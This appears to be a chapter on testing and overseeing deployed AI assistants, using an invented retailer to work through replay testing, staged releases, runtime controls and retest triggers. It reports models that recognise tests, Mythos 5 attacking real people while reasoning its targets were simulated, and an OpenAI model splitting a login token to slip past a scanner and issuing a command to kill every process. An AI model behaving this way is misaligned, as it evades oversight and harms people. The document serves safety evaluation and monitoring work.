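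These findings make a pass weaker evidence. The retailer attacked its assistant 300 times without a disclosure, which would normally put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of those runs, only 12 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 12 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The true rate may be far lower, since the model may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, but the 300 runs can't establish that.

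Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They studied Mythos 5, an earlier model that attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task during an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026. When they reran the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

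### Testing with real conversations

One remedy is to make the test look like ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took stored ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of runs from each traditional test as evaluations, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations, close to the 5.4% for live traffic.

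The researchers also used the replays as forecasts and compared them with what happened after release. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. On GPT-5.4, however, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They did better mainly where a rate had changed a lot.

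The worst prediction concerned a model that used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the replay software and the live service. They also note that a million replays will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

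Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. For coding agents, the researchers had a second model imitate the tools' responses. These imitations fooled a detector 11.6% of the time when the model had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had the original log, a copy of the code and similar aids. At 49.5%, the detector did about as well as it would have by guessing.

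The retailer tests each new version by replaying 5,000 recent customer-service conversations with a dummy payment system. It uses only conversations from customers who have agreed to this. It still runs its attack tests, since ordinary conversations contain few attacks.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first. Suppose the retailer's customer-service assistant receives 500,000 requests a day, and 1% of them go to a new version. If one reply in 1,000 contains a serious error, the retailer can expect five such errors a day. Monitoring that detects a fifth of them will find one a day on average, with a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of finding none on a given day.

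A clean first day is therefore very weak evidence. After three days, the chance of detecting nothing falls to 5%, and about 15 customers have received a bad reply. A full release would have produced 1,500 bad replies in the same time.

The old version makes mistakes too, so the retailer usually wants to know whether the new one makes more. Finding out takes longer. Suppose the old version fails once in 1,000 replies and the retailer sets an alarm for 16 or more detected failures in ten days. The alarm has a 5% chance of going off if the failure rate hasn't changed, and an 84% chance if it has doubled. With 5% of the traffic, the same comparison takes two days.

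Low-volume systems need a larger first stage. The invoice-dispute assistant handles about 274 disputes a day, so a 1% stage would send roughly three a day to the new version. At a costly-error rate of 1.6%, the new version would make one such error about every 23 days. The retailer therefore starts with a quarter of the disputes, which produces about one costly error a day.

Some faults take time to appear, however much the system is used. Anthropic has committed to keeping any change that might make Claude Code less capable in limited use for a set time, called a soak period. The retailer sends invoices monthly, so a new version of the dispute assistant stays in its first stage until one billing date has passed.

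### Detecting failures in live use

Better detection can shorten the wait. If monitoring in the 1% stage found three fifths of the failures instead of one fifth, the chance of a day with no detections would fall from 37% to 5%.

User complaints are a slow way to detect problems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* recounts that users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. The reports were hard to tell from normal variation, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. The investigation found three infrastructure bugs.

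Logs can reveal a change sooner. During the Claude Code problems of 2026, a customer named Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to LeadDev, she concluded that the assistant had shifted from reading files first to editing them straight away. A team can notice such a shift without grading any answers. The retailer similarly tracks how often its assistant opens the delivery record before it proposes an amount.

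Many companies now also use a language model to monitor an agent by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties this kind of monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. The retailer therefore bases its most important alarms on the payment log and the database, which record what the assistant did regardless of the reasons it gave.

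### Controls that act while the system runs

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a format for writing an agent's limits as a policy that software enforces while the agent works. According to Microsoft, the policy defines which tools and data each agent may use, which actions it may take, and under what conditions. The policy can require approval before a sensitive or irreversible action, and administrators can block an agent or revoke its access. Microsoft pairs these policies with records of what agents do and when a rule takes effect, so people can intervene. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*, adds that developers can place the controls inside an agent's workflow.

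The retailer uses six kinds of control on its dispute assistant and tests each one separately.

| Control | What it does | How the retailer tests it | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limit | Opens only the records of the customer in the dispute | Requests another customer's contract directly from the database | A clerk handles the dispute by hand, for about $27 |
| Output filter | Blocks replies that contain another customer's prices | Sends it replies with and without planted prices | A customer waits for a correct answer |
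| Human approval | An employee checks every amount | Plants wrong amounts among the proposals | Rechecking a correct amount takes five minutes, or $6.67 |
| Spending limit | Stops credits above $50,000 a day | Sends a flood of disputes to a dummy payment system | Customers wait a day for refunds they are owed |
| Rollback | Restores the last approved version | Restores it every quarter and times the switch | Customers lose the new version's improvements |
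| Shutdown | Stops the assistant and sends disputes to clerks | Stops it in the middle of a task and looks for half-finished credits | Clerks do the extra work, at about $5,500 a day |

The permission test bypasses the model because the assistant might refuse a request for another customer's contract even if the database would return it. Testing only through the assistant could miss that flaw.

A control that checks one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence. In another case at OpenAI, a scanner blocked the long-running model after detecting a login token in the model's code. The model then split the token in two and rejoined the pieces when the code ran, so the code the scanner checked no longer contained the whole token. OpenAI paused internal access and added a monitor that follows the entire session and can interrupt it. The user can then let the work continue if the alarm was false.

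OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The retailer rates a near miss by what could have happened, so it would have rated that command as severe.

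### What false alarms cost

When failures are rare, even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a filter catches 80% of the 500 bad replies the customer-service assistant gives each day after full release, and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It raises about 5,400 alarms a day, of which only 400, or 7%, are real. At two minutes each, checking them takes 180 hours and costs $14,400 a day. If the retailer cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the daily cost falls to about $2,400 and 44% of the alarms are real. People are also more likely to read alarms carefully when nearly half are real. OpenAI made its first safeguards cautious on purpose and has since been tuning them to interrupt users less.

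The cost of approvals adds up in the same way. Oliver Wyman's *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?* reports a survey by the consultancy in which 70% of chief information officers required human approval at each step an agent takes, and only 10% could provide core governance information for every agent in use. If the dispute assistant took 20 steps per dispute and each approval took ten seconds, the retailer would spend $444,000 a year on approvals, more than a fifth of what the assistant saves. The retailer therefore requires approval only for the proposed amount.

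### What triggers a retest

Companies often rerun their tests only after a noteworthy change, such as a new model, according to Forrester's *Please test your AI agents like at all*. The retailer has a longer list of changes that prompt a retest.

| Event | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any edit to the prompt | All of the system's tests |
| A new model or reasoning setting | All tests, new human grading and the reviewer catch rate |
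| A new tool or permission | All attack tests and every case that uses the tool, after reassessing the risk tier |
| A changed contract, policy or search index | Cases that depend on the changed material, plus 100 others at random |
| A new group of users or a new language | New cases written for that group, plus the disclosure tests |
| An incident or near miss | The reproduced failure, its variations and all permanent tests |
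| No known change for a month | The standard monthly tests |

Every retest includes the tests with a limit of zero. The 100 random cases are there because people guess wrongly about what a change will affect. Anthropic made that mistake with its instruction to write shorter replies.

If the vendor makes a change without announcing it, none of this catches the change until the next monthly test. Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026) uses the term "behavioral drift" for live outputs that diverge from the behaviour a company tested. To look for it, the retailer runs 100 randomly chosen disputes every day, for $20, and raises an alarm if six or more amounts are wrong. If accuracy stays at 98%, this causes about six false alarms a year. If accuracy falls to 90%, the alarm has a 94% chance of going off on the first day. A fall to 96% would set it off on only about one day in five, so the retailer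 also looks at weekly totals.

### Changing the model

Murphy (2026), in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, asked seven IT leaders in November what challenges they expected in 2027. Their concerns included changing models, agents' permissions and the difficulty of measuring business value, and the advice in the headline is to retest whenever a model changes. IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier* explains that a new model needs extensive evaluation because its behaviour is hard to predict, and that connected agents complicate the switch further.

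Verint's replacement of the model behind its question-answering service, described earlier, is a rare public example of a model replacement with test results. The tests exposed problems with three of the eleven candidates. If each of the three assessors spent five minutes on each of the 146 hand-graded answers, the grading took about 37 hours in total, a small effort for a service that handles millions of chats a month.

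MIT researchers ran a test closer to the retailer's work, though they compared models without replacing one. In an account published by the World Economic Forum, they describe building agents to resolve errors in supplier invoices for a company that processes over $75 billion in invoices a year. They ran four model configurations on the same 44 invoices. A sample of that size is enough to reveal a large difference, but at 90% accuracy the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

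The retailer's own migration is invented, but its costs follow from the earlier figures.

| Task | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,030 test runs | – | $206 |
| Two people grade 100 explanations | 17 | $1,333 |
| Reviewers check 800 disputes with planted errors | 67 | $5,333 |
| An engineer adapts the prompt | 24 | $1,920 |
| Total | 108 | $8,792 |

The retailer's old model got 12 amounts wrong in 630 disputes, and the new one gets nine wrong. But the old model got seven of those nine right, and all seven involve deposits on returned pallets. The new model is more accurate overall but would give worse service to customers who return pallets. The retailer therefore compares the two models dispute by dispute, fixes the pallet fault and tests the fix on new cases before it switches.

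### From an incident to a new test

Six weeks after release, a customer's dispute reaches 34 messages. By then the assistant no longer follows its instruction to refer disputes with a missing delivery record. It proposes that the customer pay $1,840, a reviewer approves this, and the customer pays and complains. The retailer responds in four steps.

1. **Contain the fault.** The software sends every dispute longer than 15 messages to a clerk. Staff correct the invoice and search the logs for similar cases, where they find three more customers to repay.
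2. **Write a test.** An engineer replays the conversation 20 times, and the assistant repeats the mistake in 11 of them. The conversation and ten variations join the permanent tests.
3. **Review the threshold.** One incident doesn't show that the minimum was wrong. But planted errors show that reviewers catch only 40% of wrong amounts in long disputes, and the 96% minimum assumed that they catch half. To keep wrong amounts that reach customers below 2%, the minimum for long disputes rises to 96.7%.
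4. **Review the risk tier.** The assistant stays in the middle tier, because staff could put things right by correcting the account. If the retailer had stopped a shop's deliveries over the false debt, the consequence rating would rise to 4. The assistant would then move to the high tier and need an independent assessment, at about $9,200.

OpenAI followed a similar sequence with its long-running model and reports that improving the model's performance on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, though it gives no figures. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three conditions for resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how AISI designs the tests. The institute had met these conditions by October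 and could resume most of the work. Setting such conditions when the tests are paused makes it harder to restart early under pressure.

### What managers need to see each month

The retailer's managers get four figures a month, each of which can lead to a decision:

- **Serious failures per 100,000 live cases, next to the rate that testing predicted.** If the live rate is three times the prediction, the tests need work before anyone relies on the next pass.
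- **The share of serious failures that monitoring found before a customer did.** A low share means that future releases should spend longer in the first stage.
- **The number of systems running an untested configuration.** Each needs a retest or a rollback.
- **Hours spent on false alarms.** A rising figure is a reason to tune a filter before staff start to ignore it.

The list omits the number of tests run, because a team can raise it without making anything safer. Managers also see several months at once, because small counts vary a lot by chance. If customers report an average of four serious failures a month, they will report seven or more in about one month in nine, even when nothing has changed.
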